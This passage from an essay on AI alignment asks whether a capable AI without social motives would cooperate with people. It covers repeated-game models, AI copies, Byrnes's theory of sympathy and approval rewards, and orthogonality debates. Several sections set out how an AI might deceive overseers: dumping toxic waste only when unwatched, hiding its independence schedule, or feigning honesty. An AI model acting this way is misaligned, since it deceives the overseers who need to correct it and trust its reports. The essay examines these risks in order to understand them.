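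| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | none below 1 | – | none below 1 |

When $P$ reaches 3, the AI does as well alone as with an honest supplier. The game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and the AI won't cooperate at any discount factor below 1.

The last column, which assumes $S=0$, follows a refinement that Andres uses. The simple condition assumes that the partner will cooperate until somebody cheats. An AI that thinks this is only 50% likely must also consider the sucker's payoff, $S$, which it gets if it cooperates and the partner doesn't. In laboratory experiments with human players, Andres found that people cooperated more when the sucker's payoff was higher, although under the simple condition it should make no difference. They also cooperated more when they could talk first.

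### What this means for the laboratory

If the AI and the supplier trade monthly, even a $\delta$ of 0.8 is easy to reach, because it corresponds to an interest rate of 25% a month. An agent that wants the best battery it can make over the next twenty years would be far more patient than that. If its $\delta$ were 0.99, it would cooperate until $P$ reached about 2.98, which is almost as much as cooperation offers. So impatience is unlikely to be the reason a capable asocial agent would betray people.

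Weak detection is a likelier cause. Suppose that the AI shaves a little off every payment and that the supplier has a probability $q$ of noticing each time. The same comparison of totals gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{(T-R)+q(R-P)}$$

With the original payoffs and a one-in-four chance of detection, the threshold is $2/(2+0.5) = 0.8$. Auditing this poor has the same effect as raising $P$ from 1 to 2.5. An agent that hides its actions better than people do faces a lower $q$, which fits Grace's suspicion that incentives restrain capable agents less.

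Retaliation is also rarely permanent, since suppliers need customers. The lecture notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* work out what happens if the wronged side stops cooperating for a fixed number of rounds and then forgives. For payoffs like these, three rounds of punishment deter defection only if the discount factor is at least about 0.544, and two rounds only if it is at least about 0.618. A single round is not enough at any discount factor below 1.

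A known ending is worse for cooperation than any of these. As the notes show, if both sides know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to be honest in it. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they cheat in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Suppose the AI expects its own refinery to open in March 2031 and the supplier knows the date. On this reasoning, their cooperation would collapse immediately, years before the refinery was ready. If the opening date is uncertain, cooperation can survive, because the uncertainty only lowers $\delta$. An AI that meant to become independent would therefore have a reason to keep its schedule secret.

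When $P$ rises, the supplier can offer the AI better terms. Honest dealing creates 6 units a round, 3 for each side. If the AI can get 2.5 alone, the supplier could accept 2.25 and give the AI 3.75. That brings the AI's threshold back to $(5-3.75)/(5-2.5) = 0.5$ and raises the supplier's own to about 0.69. Even at $P=3$, a split of 4 to 2 would work if both sides were fairly patient. The supplier has no better terms left to offer only when the AI can make 5 alone, because the supplier can get 1 without the AI and would accept no less. So when an agent can do as well alone as under the existing bargain, the bargain changes but need not end. People's share may shrink well before they stop being useful to the agent.

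### Copies in place of colleagues

Instead of cooperating with people or working alone, an AI can work with copies of itself, an approach that Evans and colleagues describe and that is already in use. An agent with a hard task can start copies of itself, give each one part of the work and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck can start copies of its own.

Copies of the laboratory AI have an advantage over any human partner because they all want denser batteries and none cares which copy makes the breakthrough. A copy gains nothing by cheating another, so they need neither contracts nor retaliation to cooperate. This depends on the goal. If each copy wanted a high reading on its own meter, or wanted above all to keep itself running, they would compete for the same electricity even though their goals were worded identically.

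Copies might be less good at invention. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes human societies as "collective brains", whose innovations come mostly from luck, small improvements and new combinations of old ideas. How well this works depends on how much people interact, how accurately they pass things on and how much their ideas differ. A team of copies should excel at interacting and passing things on. With a backup, it could not lose a skill the way the Greenlanders lost kayak making. But it would start with very little variety in its ideas. The AI could send its copies to work on different problems for a while, or hire models from other companies. Either would bring back some of the difficulty of dealing with others, because a copy that has learned different things may come to want different things, and a hired model may never have shared the AI's goals.

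Mathematicians used to need colleagues to suggest ideas, check proofs and explain results. By late 2026, machines had done all three in the work on the Riemann hypothesis, the Fourier transform and fast multiplication. In terms of the repeated game, $P$ has risen steeply for an AI that wants theorems. It could continue without mathematicians' cooperation, though it would still need someone to keep the computers running.

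### What still needs people

An agent would depend heavily on other people to keep its computers running. Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that if a million times as many agents suddenly started improving software, limits on hardware and energy would soon hold them back. He cites the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which has long used its fastest chips, along with large teams of people and computers, to design faster ones without causing runaway growth. Vinding adds that a firm like Intel depends entirely on the rest of the world economy. The example is weaker evidence about future AI, because people did much of Intel's design work and set its pace. The dependence on the rest of the economy is harder to dismiss, since a chip design is useless without a factory that can make the chip.

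In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, Agüera y Arcas contrasts New Yorkers with the Pirahã, a people of the Amazon who can walk into the jungle with no tools and come out three days later with baskets of food. Specialisation has made city dwellers productive but unable to survive on their own. If an electromagnetic pulse destroyed the electronics of the United States, he expects mass death would soon follow there, while the Pirahã would not notice. An AI in a data centre depends on other people even more than a New Yorker does, because it would stop running as soon as the power failed.

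The laboratory AI therefore still needs miners, electricians, chip makers and furnace repairers. Robots may take over these jobs one at a time, and a miner doesn't have to be human or share human values. The AI also needs legal standing. Salib and Goldstein explain that AI systems are currently the property of the companies that build them. The systems can't own a furnace, enforce a contract or keep what they earn, and their owners may switch them off. Grace likewise stresses that what people get from a society depends on whether it employs them, pays them and listens to them. Intelligence alone doesn't secure legal rights or this kind of treatment, because other people have to grant them. An AI could work through a human owner or a front company, but it would then depend on the owner or the people running the company.

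Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. They argue that under present law people and AIs each have reason to strike first, since the owner of a misaligned AI wants to reprogram it and the AI wants to prevent this. Regular trade would give both sides something to lose by fighting. They think people could remain worth trading with long after AIs surpass them at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour the AI can design 20 cells or inspect 10 furnaces, while a technician can design 1 cell or inspect 5 furnaces. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 2 designs for each inspection it does, while the technician gives up only a fifth of one. If the technician does 5 inspections in exchange for 5 designs, the AI saves half an hour, in which it can design 10 cells. It gives 5 of those designs to the technician and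 keeps 5, and the technician ends the hour with 5 designs instead of 1.

Easy copying weakens this argument. The AI could continue its design work while another copy inspected the furnaces, so an inspection would cost only some computing time and electricity. While chips are scarce, that could be expensive enough to leave work for the technician. If chips became plentiful, in theory some price would still make the trade worthwhile for both sides, but it might be too low for the technician to live on. Salib and Goldstein accept that sufficiently powerful systems might need nothing from people and run no risk in attacking them, a possibility on which arguments about human extinction rely. An AI that valued the technicians for their own sake would still have a reason to look after them then, but the asocial AI, which valued them only for the inspections, would not.

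## Whether concern for others' approval has to be built in

Most people would feel bad about harming the technicians and would hate to be known for it, so they don't need a trade agreement to stop them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains produce motives, thinks these reactions come from machinery that humans are born with. In his view, an AI without that machinery could learn everything about people and still not care about them.

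### Sympathy and approval as rewards

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes that the brain has a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, builds its concepts from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits that genes specify. It provides rewards, much like a reward function in reinforcement learning, so that food feels good to a hungry person and pain feels bad. But the steering part cannot read the learning part's concepts. Evolution could not have wired in a reward for the thought "my sister got the job", because no newborn has a concept of a job.

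Fear of spiders shows how the brain might get round this. The brainstem reacts to small skittering shapes, and the learning part gradually works out which ideas go with that reaction. After that, a warning about a spider behind the sofa is enough to cause alarm. Byrnes proposes that reactions to people develop in a similar way:

1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about another person".
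2. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws attention away from one's own body. If the idea of a feeling is active at that moment, it probably concerns the other person.
3. A predictor that learned from one's own pleasure and displeasure picks up the idea, and so tells the steering part how the other person seems to feel.
4. The steering part issues a reward. If the other person counts as a friend, their pleasure feels good and their displeasure feels bad. If they count as an enemy, it is the other way round. The reaction is stronger when the encounter seems important, as it does with a boss.

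Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, divides the results into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Sympathy Reward arises when a person believes that a friend, or someone they admire, feels good or bad. The signal has the same sign as the other person's feeling, so a friend's suffering is unpleasant and relieving it feels better. The same signal can also lead people to avoid thinking about the suffering, since that makes them feel better too.

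Approval Reward, the reward we get when others feel good about us, needs no circuit beyond the one that responds to other people's feelings. When someone makes eye contact or says hello, they catch our attention while they are thinking about us. The circuit therefore often fires in response to how they feel about us, and we learn to want them to feel good about us in particular.

In this theory, a reward is a signal in the brain that shapes what a person wants. Someone who helps others for a reward is therefore not necessarily selfish, because they may come to want a friend to stop suffering. This fits the "empathy-altruism hypothesis" that Batson (2009) describes in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, which holds that feelings such as sympathy and tenderness produce a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare.

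### Imagined observers

Both rewards can come from a thought alone. Someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased then, even with nobody else there. Byrnes thinks this happens because the brain generalises before it sends the reward. If the reward depended only on what was in view, a person could stop fearing a spider by closing their eyes.

Approval can therefore come from people who are only imagined. Byrnes (2025) guesses in *Social drives 2* that a typical person might picture how they look to others 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, and get a little reward each time. He thinks this is often what pride is. If a teenager's friends like baggy jeans, putting on a pair feels good even in an empty house, because the teenager half-imagines the friends' reaction. Mocking a stranger's skinny jeans feels good for the same reason.

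Whose approval people want affects which standards they adopt. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, whose opinions seem irrelevant to them. Approval Reward is innate, so it is not itself a society-derived value, but it turns other people's standards into final goals. An agent without it could still learn those standards as facts about what people approve of. Sympathy Reward differs because it could make an agent care about others even if no society had taught it anything.

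Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, uses approval to explain long-term plans. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years signs up for a chemistry class. She has never been a doctor, so no past reward for being one can have taught her to take the class. Something must make the class attractive now, and Byrnes thinks it is almost always the approval she gets or imagines. He says much the same about a person who saves for three months to buy a car. The saver is already proud, and has probably been telling friends about the progress, so saving brings some pleasure now as well as discomfort.

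This probably gives approval too much credit. If thoughts can bring rewards, the saver could also enjoy picturing a drive to the coast with nobody watching, and people do sometimes save in secret for things their friends would laugh at. Even if human planning did depend on approval, Byrnes wouldn't expect an asocial agent to plan badly. He thinks an AI without Approval Reward would have preferences about the future and act on them directly, as AlphaZero gives up a piece now to win forty moves later.

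### How much of this is established

Byrnes considers the division of the brain, the innate detectors and the learned predictors "rock-solid", and he feels "pretty good" about the brief shift of attention. He says the circuit that turns all this into sympathy and approval is much more speculative and at best oversimplified. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, he says the neurons that would mark someone as friend or enemy are, to his knowledge, "not yet known to science".

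There is better evidence for the behaviour that the circuit is meant to explain. Almost all animals treat members of their own species in special ways, for instance in mating and parenting. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they felt friendly towards. He concedes that a rat need not simulate another rat's feelings to do this, because it might just find the squeak of a contented rat rewarding.

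If one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for praise, he also needs to explain why some people have much of one and little of the other. He answers that the difference depends on when the circuit fires. In someone who barely reacts to a face across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact, it fires mostly when others are thinking about them, so they learn to want admiration more than other people's happiness. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory now fits whether or not the two motives go together.

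Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes another explanation psychologists give for norms, in which people have a "norm system", a set of mechanisms for learning the local rules, following them and punishing those who break them. On this account, norm-following could come from these mechanisms rather than being a by-product of wanting to be liked.

A reader pointed out to Byrnes that the desire for approval cannot explain how people started punishing liars. If nobody had ever seen a liar punished, nobody could expect to win approval by punishing one. Byrnes replied that punishment might begin with ordinary conflicts. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each stands in the other's way and may come to treat her as an enemy. Everyone learns from such quarrels that anger at somebody is a sign of disliking what they do. People can then show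 their friends that they value honesty by getting angry at liars.

The argument about machines depends on only two claims, whatever the details of the circuit. The first is that some innate machinery makes people care what others think. The second is that learning about people is not enough to produce the same concern. Byrnes supports the second claim, which matters more for AI, with an argument about training.

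### What a hidden reward button would teach

Suppose that somebody secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. One might hope that the robot would come to take pride in following them, as a person does. Byrnes thinks it would instead want to be noticed following the rules, and would be ruthless and deceptive underneath. (The button has to be secret because a robot that knew about it might want the button itself, and try to seize it.)

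Byrnes (2025) gives the reason in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*. An overseer can only punish what it detects, so a penalty for breaking a rule is the same signal as a penalty for getting caught. Suppose the laboratory AI produces 100 batches of toxic waste and an overseer watches it deal with 80. The AI gains 1 point for the time it saves by dumping a batch in the river, but loses 5 points if the overseer sees it.

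| Habit | 80 watched batches | 20 unwatched batches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always treat the waste | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always dump it | −320 | 20 | −300 |
| Dump it only when unwatched | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Training therefore favours the last habit, provided the AI can tell when somebody is watching. If it couldn't, it would lose 3 points on average each time it dumped, and training would favour honest treatment, so the danger grows as the AI becomes more capable. Byrnes doubts that tricking the AI with fake opportunities and punishing it for taking them would help. A prisoner whom the guards catch and punish several times still wants to leave, but he learns which escapes fail.

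If the overseer watched every batch, honest treatment and selective dumping would score the same, so training would favor neither. The result would then depend on which habit was easier to learn. Byrnes suspects that coming across as honest is easier to learn than being honest, because an agent that talks to people has to predict their reactions anyway.

He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does or on the state of the world. The robot's button is behaviorist in this sense, because it does nothing when the robot merely considers breaking a rule. In his theory, human concern for approval also responds to thoughts. A chemist who considers dumping the waste at night may picture a colleague's face and feel ashamed before doing anything, even though nobody is at the river bank to see.

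This argument rests on how learning works, and the table only illustrates it. Byrnes acknowledges that training does not always find the highest-scoring habit. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when training produces agents that think about their reward, rather than just act in ways that earn it. In the model, more varied training makes agents that think about their reward more likely. This is consistent with Byrnes's worry about broadly capable agents, but such a simple model can't show how often real agents will think this way.

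### Whether the motive could appear by itself

For AI systems built on reinforcement learning, Byrnes concludes that there will be "no Approval Reward at all" unless programmers put it into the reward function. He doesn't expect this to happen by default. Nobody yet knows how to write such a reward, and nobody has fully worked out how the human version operates. An AI also wouldn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other children. Even a developer who could add the motive might leave it out in order to keep up with competitors. (He sets language models aside, because they can pick up approval-seeking behaviour by imitating people who have the motive.)

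Byrnes's conclusion that concern for approval has to be built in is trivially true of a reward function, which contains only what somebody puts in it. The more important question is whether an equivalent concern could develop during training. Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated drivers by self-play, and the drivers learned to give way at junctions only with the help of human driving data, which gives Byrnes some support.

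A difficulty for his view is that evolution produced Approval Reward in humans without anyone designing it, presumably because ancestors who cared what the group thought left more descendants. If developers let thousands of AIs with different reward functions live and compete together, and bred from the successful ones, a similar motive might appear without anyone intending it. But that motive need not be directed at people, since AIs that evolved among other AIs might want only one another's approval.

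### People with weak social motives

Some humans seem to lack these motives, which allows a rough test of whether ability depends on them. Byrnes suggests that sociopaths, as he calls them, have low physiological arousal. Since arousal multiplies social rewards but not hunger, they would feel social rewards only faintly while wanting food as much as anyone. He uses this to explain why they play for pity, a habit that the psychologist Martha Stout treats as a warning sign. Most people seldom try it because they find it painful to look pathetic, but it works for someone who doesn't mind.

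People high in psychopathy, a trait that includes callousness and manipulation, score only slightly lower on intelligence tests than other people. If reasoning depended on social motives, they should score much lower. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera et al., 2019) combined the available studies and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and total psychopathy scores, which means that one accounts for about half a percent of the variation in the other. Single studies mostly agree. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* found no significant link among people outside prisons. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making* reports correlations of 0.12 to 0.19 between parts of psychopathy and a reasoning test among some 60 offenders, which are too weak to distinguish from chance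 in so small a group.

Success at work, by contrast, requires other people's help. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people, though not all the samples measured psychopathy. It found that higher psychopathy went with somewhat worse job performance. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) used 92 samples and found that people with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. These differences are small, and they give little support to the idea that someone must care about others to get on among them.

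The poor decisions of people with psychopathy may not even reflect a lack of social motives. In the study of offenders, those who scored higher on the antisocial part of psychopathy made riskier choices in a dice game (their scores correlated at −0.35 with the quality of their decisions), but callousness showed no such link. Perhaps impulsiveness holds such people back, and a machine need not be impulsive.

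Psychopathy scores are also a poor measure of weak feeling. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* combined eight studies, mostly of male offenders, averaging about 275 people each. The correlation between psychopathy and emotional responsiveness was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.09. Byrnes could reply that diagnoses of antisocial personality mix people with low arousal and people with uncontrolled anger, so averages hide the group he has in mind. He has suggested such a division, but he calls it a low-confidence guess.

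Even a person with no social feeling would be an imperfect model of the laboratory AI, because other people talked to them as a baby, sent them to school and rewarded them for behaving. Some were also treated badly. *A meta-analysis of childhood maltreatment in relation to psychopathic traits* reports a correlation of 0.20 between childhood maltreatment and psychopathy across 32 results, though this doesn't show that one causes the other. Such people may also have taken ambitions such as wealth or status from those around them, and those are society-derived values even when their owner cares about nobody. They also live among people who mostly keep their word, so they can benefit from trust that they do little to maintain. The human evidence suggests that an adult can reason well without much sympathy or concern for approval, but it can't show that a mind could become capable without a society,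 or that a population of such minds would function.

### Proposals for building social motives in

The idea of giving machines social drives is older than Byrnes's theory. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) argued that human values have three components: the values of mammals in general, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. They based the mammalian component on seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Under their proposal, an AI would start with a rough model of these and refine it by watching people. Because it would begin closer to the truth, it would need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes, such as a household robot cooking the family pet because it is nutritious.

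Their proposal was conceptual, and they did not test any system. It also deals mainly with knowledge. A better starting guess about what people value helps an AI that already aims to act on those values, but the battery AI would use the same guess to negotiate with suppliers. Designers would presumably also want an AI to understand rage without having it.

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, a more recent paper on artificial empathy, Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to have similar internal activity whether a text concerned the model itself or somebody else. They expected a system that represents others much as it represents itself to have less reason to deceive them. In a test scenario, the share of deceptive answers from one small model fell from 73.6% to 17.2%. The effect is large, but the test was narrow and the model had already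 learned from human writing. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes holds that a desire fades unless rewards continue to support it, which is a reason to doubt that such changes would last in an agent that keeps learning.

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, works out what his theory would require. The AI needs concepts of human emotions, labeled so that its reward function can use them. It might learn the concepts by watching a great deal of video, and researchers would then find them in its network and label them. It also needs detectors for faces and speech, so that it applies the concepts to the people it deals with. Finally, it needs contact with live people who react to what it does. It could learn sympathy from video, but not concern for approval, because the people on the screen are never thinking about the AI.

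He would include both rewards and leave out, or greatly weaken, the two that concern enemies. Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that wanted only to see people feel good might strap everybody to a table and give them heroin. He wants the approval reward to counteract this by making the AI respect people's own preferences. But approval alone would also be dangerous, because an AI that wants people to be pleased with it now will flatter them, and one that wants them to be pleased eventually might brainwash them.

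Byrnes therefore looks for a way to make an AI proud of being honest. People can become proud of something because those they admire value it, or because they already love it. Someone might become a wine expert to impress friends, or might start out liking wine, come to admire others who know about it, and end up proud to be one of them. Byrnes prefers the second route for AI because the first mostly teaches an agent to make a good impression. An AI that disliked being confused might come to admire clear thinking and take pride in explaining things truthfully, even to people who would rather hear something else. Byrnes says he is this sort of person and admits that familiarity may be part of the appeal. This is currently his favourite plan, although he expects it to fail, because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

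### Who counts, and what happens when nobody can object

One of Byrnes's worries is whom such an AI would treat as a person. Humans sometimes fail to sympathize with people they should, as they did with slaves, and sometimes sympathize with teddy bears. An AI's detectors could make either mistake. Better detectors would not be enough, because sympathy itself creates a reason to misclassify people. If the technicians' distress is unpleasant for the laboratory AI, it can get relief by improving their working conditions or by ceasing to think of them as people. Byrnes believes that humans often do the latter, and that the wish to be seen as compassionate is one thing that stops them.

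He has also wavered on whether agents would keep following norms under a great imbalance of power. This matters because where incentives fail to make an agent follow norms, as they can between the AI and its nickel supplier, built-in motives would have to.

The pessimist's argument begins with his own honesty. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. He imagines this because getting caught is at least possible. It might be impossible to catch an AI far more capable than anyone watching it, and then nothing would stop it from lying.

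Against this, Byrnes notices that he dreads being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered when his honest disagreement annoys people. He seems to be protecting his self-image. People can also be moved by how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they could never deceive or brainwash. The historical evidence is inconclusive. Power often corrupts, but Byrnes thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while leading Singapore for three decades.

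He concludes that motives of this kind can withstand extreme differences in power, but only in the right sort of design, which nobody yet knows how to build. Part of the difficulty is deciding how long to keep teaching the AI what counts as honest. If people correct it forever, some of their corrections will eventually be wrong, perhaps because they involve technology people don't understand, and the AI will learn the wrong lesson. If they stop, the world and the AI's own ideas will keep changing until what it learned no longer means what they intended. Human pride may have the same problem, since people who lose all contact with others can go badly astray. The laboratory AI could end up similarly isolated if it still cared what the technicians thought but no longer had any reason to talk to them.

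## What models learn from human text, and what further training changes

Byrnes designed his proposals for machines that learn mostly from rewards. Developers can already give a machine something like social motives more easily, by training it on human writing. The best-known AI systems of 2026 begin this way. If these systems learn values as well as knowledge from human text, they do not start out asocial, and the question is whether later training could make them so.

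### How prediction can carry values

During pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word and then finds out which word the writer used. If it gave that word a probability of $p$, its penalty in bits is

$$\text{loss} = -\log_2 p$$

Heylighen gives the example of a sentence that begins "Killing innocent people is". If the next word is "wrong", a model that gave it a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gave it 1/64 has a loss of 6 bits. Training reduces such losses over billions of passages, and learning what writers approve of helps with this.

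A con artist has that kind of knowledge too. A language model differs in how engineers use its predictions, as Byrnes (2026) points out in a footnote to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). When a person predicts what someone will say, they predict sounds, but to say it themselves they have to send commands to the larynx. A language model's prediction of the next word can be used directly as its next word. So if it is producing a decent official's lines and predicts that the official would refuse a bribe, it refuses the bribe.

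Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models. He argues that authors mostly write what their readers will find acceptable, so a model trained on their work selects continuations that are both factually plausible and morally acceptable. He imagines asking a very clever model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. Even if the model had the information needed to turn living tissue into paperclips, he thinks there is no chance it would suggest human flesh as a raw material. His reason is that the model selects each step because it is plausible in context, not because it increases the number of paperclips.

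Heylighen's argument gives a convincing reason to expect decent behaviour by default, when an ordinary model gets an ordinary request. But the probability of a continuation depends on the text before it, and in a horror story the flesh-eating factory might be quite likely. Human writing also includes war propaganda, fraudsters' emails and many murder mysteries, and predicting a fraudster well requires modelling what the fraudster wants. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to write as almost anyone. Decent people are the most common case, but the same training also supplies the material for antisocial behaviour.

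### Whether goals and abilities are learned together

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar view without relying on how language models work. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written during a year at OpenAI, he accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but he rejects what he calls the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis. He instead proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", which holds that intelligence and good goals may point in quite different directions but are not at right angles, and that somebody normally has to make an effort to separate them.

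His evidence comes from people. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and that it helped to abolish slavery and emancipate women. He calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted the more thoughtful scientists. The war is weak evidence, because many of those scientists were Jews whom the Nazis had driven out, and they would have had to leave whether or not intellect and morality are linked.

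A reader replying to the post *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* offers another explanation of why education helps. Knowledge helps people achieve the goals they have, and most people already have some moral goals, such as reducing the suffering of those around them. A doctor who learns about germs starts washing their hands because they already wanted their patients to live. If this is right, Aaronson's examples show what knowledge does for an agent that starts with some decent goals. They would apply to a language model only if pretraining gives it such goals, not just descriptions of them.

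The philosopher Railton (2020) suggests in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that the goals and the knowledge may develop together. He points out that an infant has to learn to predict the people around it because they are the most important part of its world. By nine months infants can tell what someone is trying to do, and by sixteen months they can follow another person's attention. To predict people better, an infant has to represent their minds as distinct from its own. By the age of three or four, children object to adults' rules that they think are harmful or unfair. Railton hypothesizes that there may be a "root connection" between becoming good at noticing evidence and becoming good at noticing what matters ethically. If so, removing a machine's ethical sensitivity would also damage its general intelligence.

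He offers psychopathy as suggestive evidence, because people with the condition have trouble with attention, impulse control and long-term planning. But the pooled studies of intelligence and psychopathy found almost no correlation between the two, so this evidence is weaker than he suggests. He argues more convincingly that manipulative people can do well by exploiting a group that shares knowledge, but could not build and sustain such a group. He compares self-driving cars that pool their data with cars that each keep it for their own advantage. Pooling is certainly better for learning to drive, but a company that owned all the cars could make them share data without any of them caring about the others.

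Railton most needs to show that an agent that models other people's goals will come to give those goals weight for their own sake. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that modelling goals does not lead an agent to give them such weight. To refute the orthogonality thesis, Dung says, someone would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals in order to have or learn certain abilities. Reinforcement learning suggests that it doesn't, since engineers can train systems to score highly on nearly any reward function, including ones with mistakes in them, and some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles forever collecting points. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of reward functions could also produce a general ability to handle complex real-world tasks, which is the case that matters for the laboratory AI.

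In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepts the orthogonality thesis as a claim about possible systems. But he disputes a picture of development in which researchers make machines steadily more intelligent while a separate project tries to work out what goals to give them before it is too late. This picture assumes that adding abilities and adding goals are separate processes, an assumption he has elsewhere called the process orthogonality thesis.

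Garfinkel's example is a robot that cleans houses. If engineers reward it for removing dust, it will rip open sofa cushions to reach the dust inside and throw away dusty heirlooms. They can't write down a rule for what counts as rubbish, so they need other methods, such as having the robot learn from people's feedback. Until those methods work, they can't build a capable cleaning robot. So developing a capable system depends on techniques for giving it good goals, and people would notice a bad goal long before the system became superintelligent.

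He also gives the best reply to his own argument, which is that some work is harder to judge than cleaning. An AI that planned cities might have goals close enough to a planner's to look sensible, yet different enough to do serious harm that nobody noticed for years. He calls this range of goals an "unhappy valley". Somebody might also build a single-minded system on purpose.

Language models only partly fit his account. Pretraining teaches knowledge and values together, as he would expect. But it produces a broadly capable system without one settled character, and developers then use much less data to make it a polite assistant. If equally little data can make it something else, then goals are easier to change separately from knowledge than the cleaning robot example suggests. Some of the experiments described below provide direct evidence on this.

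### Imitation or search

Byrnes argues that the reason language models behave well will stop applying as AI advances. If an AI can found companies and run them for years, or invent new sciences, something must explain how it finds the right actions, since acting at random would not succeed. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does it. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about.

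AI systems that imitate people are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate mostly aren't. By contrast, an algorithm that searches for the action with the highest score will use any means available unless somebody works out how to stop it. Byrnes claims that today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, which is why they are fairly benign and unable to go far beyond human knowledge. Either language models stay that way and another kind of AI overtakes them, or developers find a way to make them search much more powerfully. In either case, he expects superintelligence to be ruthless unless researchers make a breakthrough.

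In the comments, Byrnes explains what he means by going far beyond human knowledge. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they would invent new sciences and industries, as humanity did after 30,000 BC. He thinks that current models could not. They would have to store whole new fields of knowledge, which he believes requires repeated changes to their internal settings, and they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right. If they instead kept what worked, the test of what works would be an objective, and over the centuries it would dilute whatever they had learned from people.

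A simple model shows how this dilution could happen. When developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, they often subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the starting probability of an action, $r(a)$ its score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\, e^{\,r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the laboratory AI starts as a language model that would dump toxic waste in the river once in every 1,000 opportunities, and that dumping the waste scores 1 point more than treating it.

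| Strength of the penalty ($\beta$) | Probability of dumping after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

With a strong penalty, the AI keeps the human habit even though the score favours dumping. But if training happens in rounds, and the penalty applies only to departures from the round before, each round multiplies the odds of dumping by $e^{1/\beta}$. Even with $\beta = 1$, the AI would dump the waste more often than not after seven rounds, so what it learned from people would only delay the change.

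One of Byrnes's commenters doubted that the objective would ever be the only influence. Developers could keep training a model's character while it learned, and the model could judge new experiences by the values it already had, as people do. The commenter thought it more than 50% likely that AIs trained this way would stay nice. In the model above, character training lowers the score for dumping, and if it takes off more than 1 point, dumping becomes rarer every round. But a grader can take off points only for what it detects, a problem Byrnes raised about rewards in general.

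Another commenter asked why one couldn't imitate the process by which people invent things. Human inventors search for what works, yet most are not ruthless, so a good enough imitation might also search without being ruthless. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an advanced branch of mathematics, but not the process by which Joe learned it. He doesn't think notes could make up for this, since a succession of workers who each had an hour and passed notes to the next could not invent linear algebra. It takes longer than an hour to absorb the ideas well enough to add to them.

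A third objection was that dishonesty is harder to sustain than Byrnes allows. Someone who only pretends to care about their friends has to keep track of both the pretence and the truth, and people are good at spotting such pretence. Overseers could have an even greater advantage with an AI, since they can examine its internal workings and rerun its choices. Byrnes thinks keeping track of both is easy, since people do something similar whenever they discuss a television show's plot and then its actors. He says lying is tiring mainly for those who feel bad about it.

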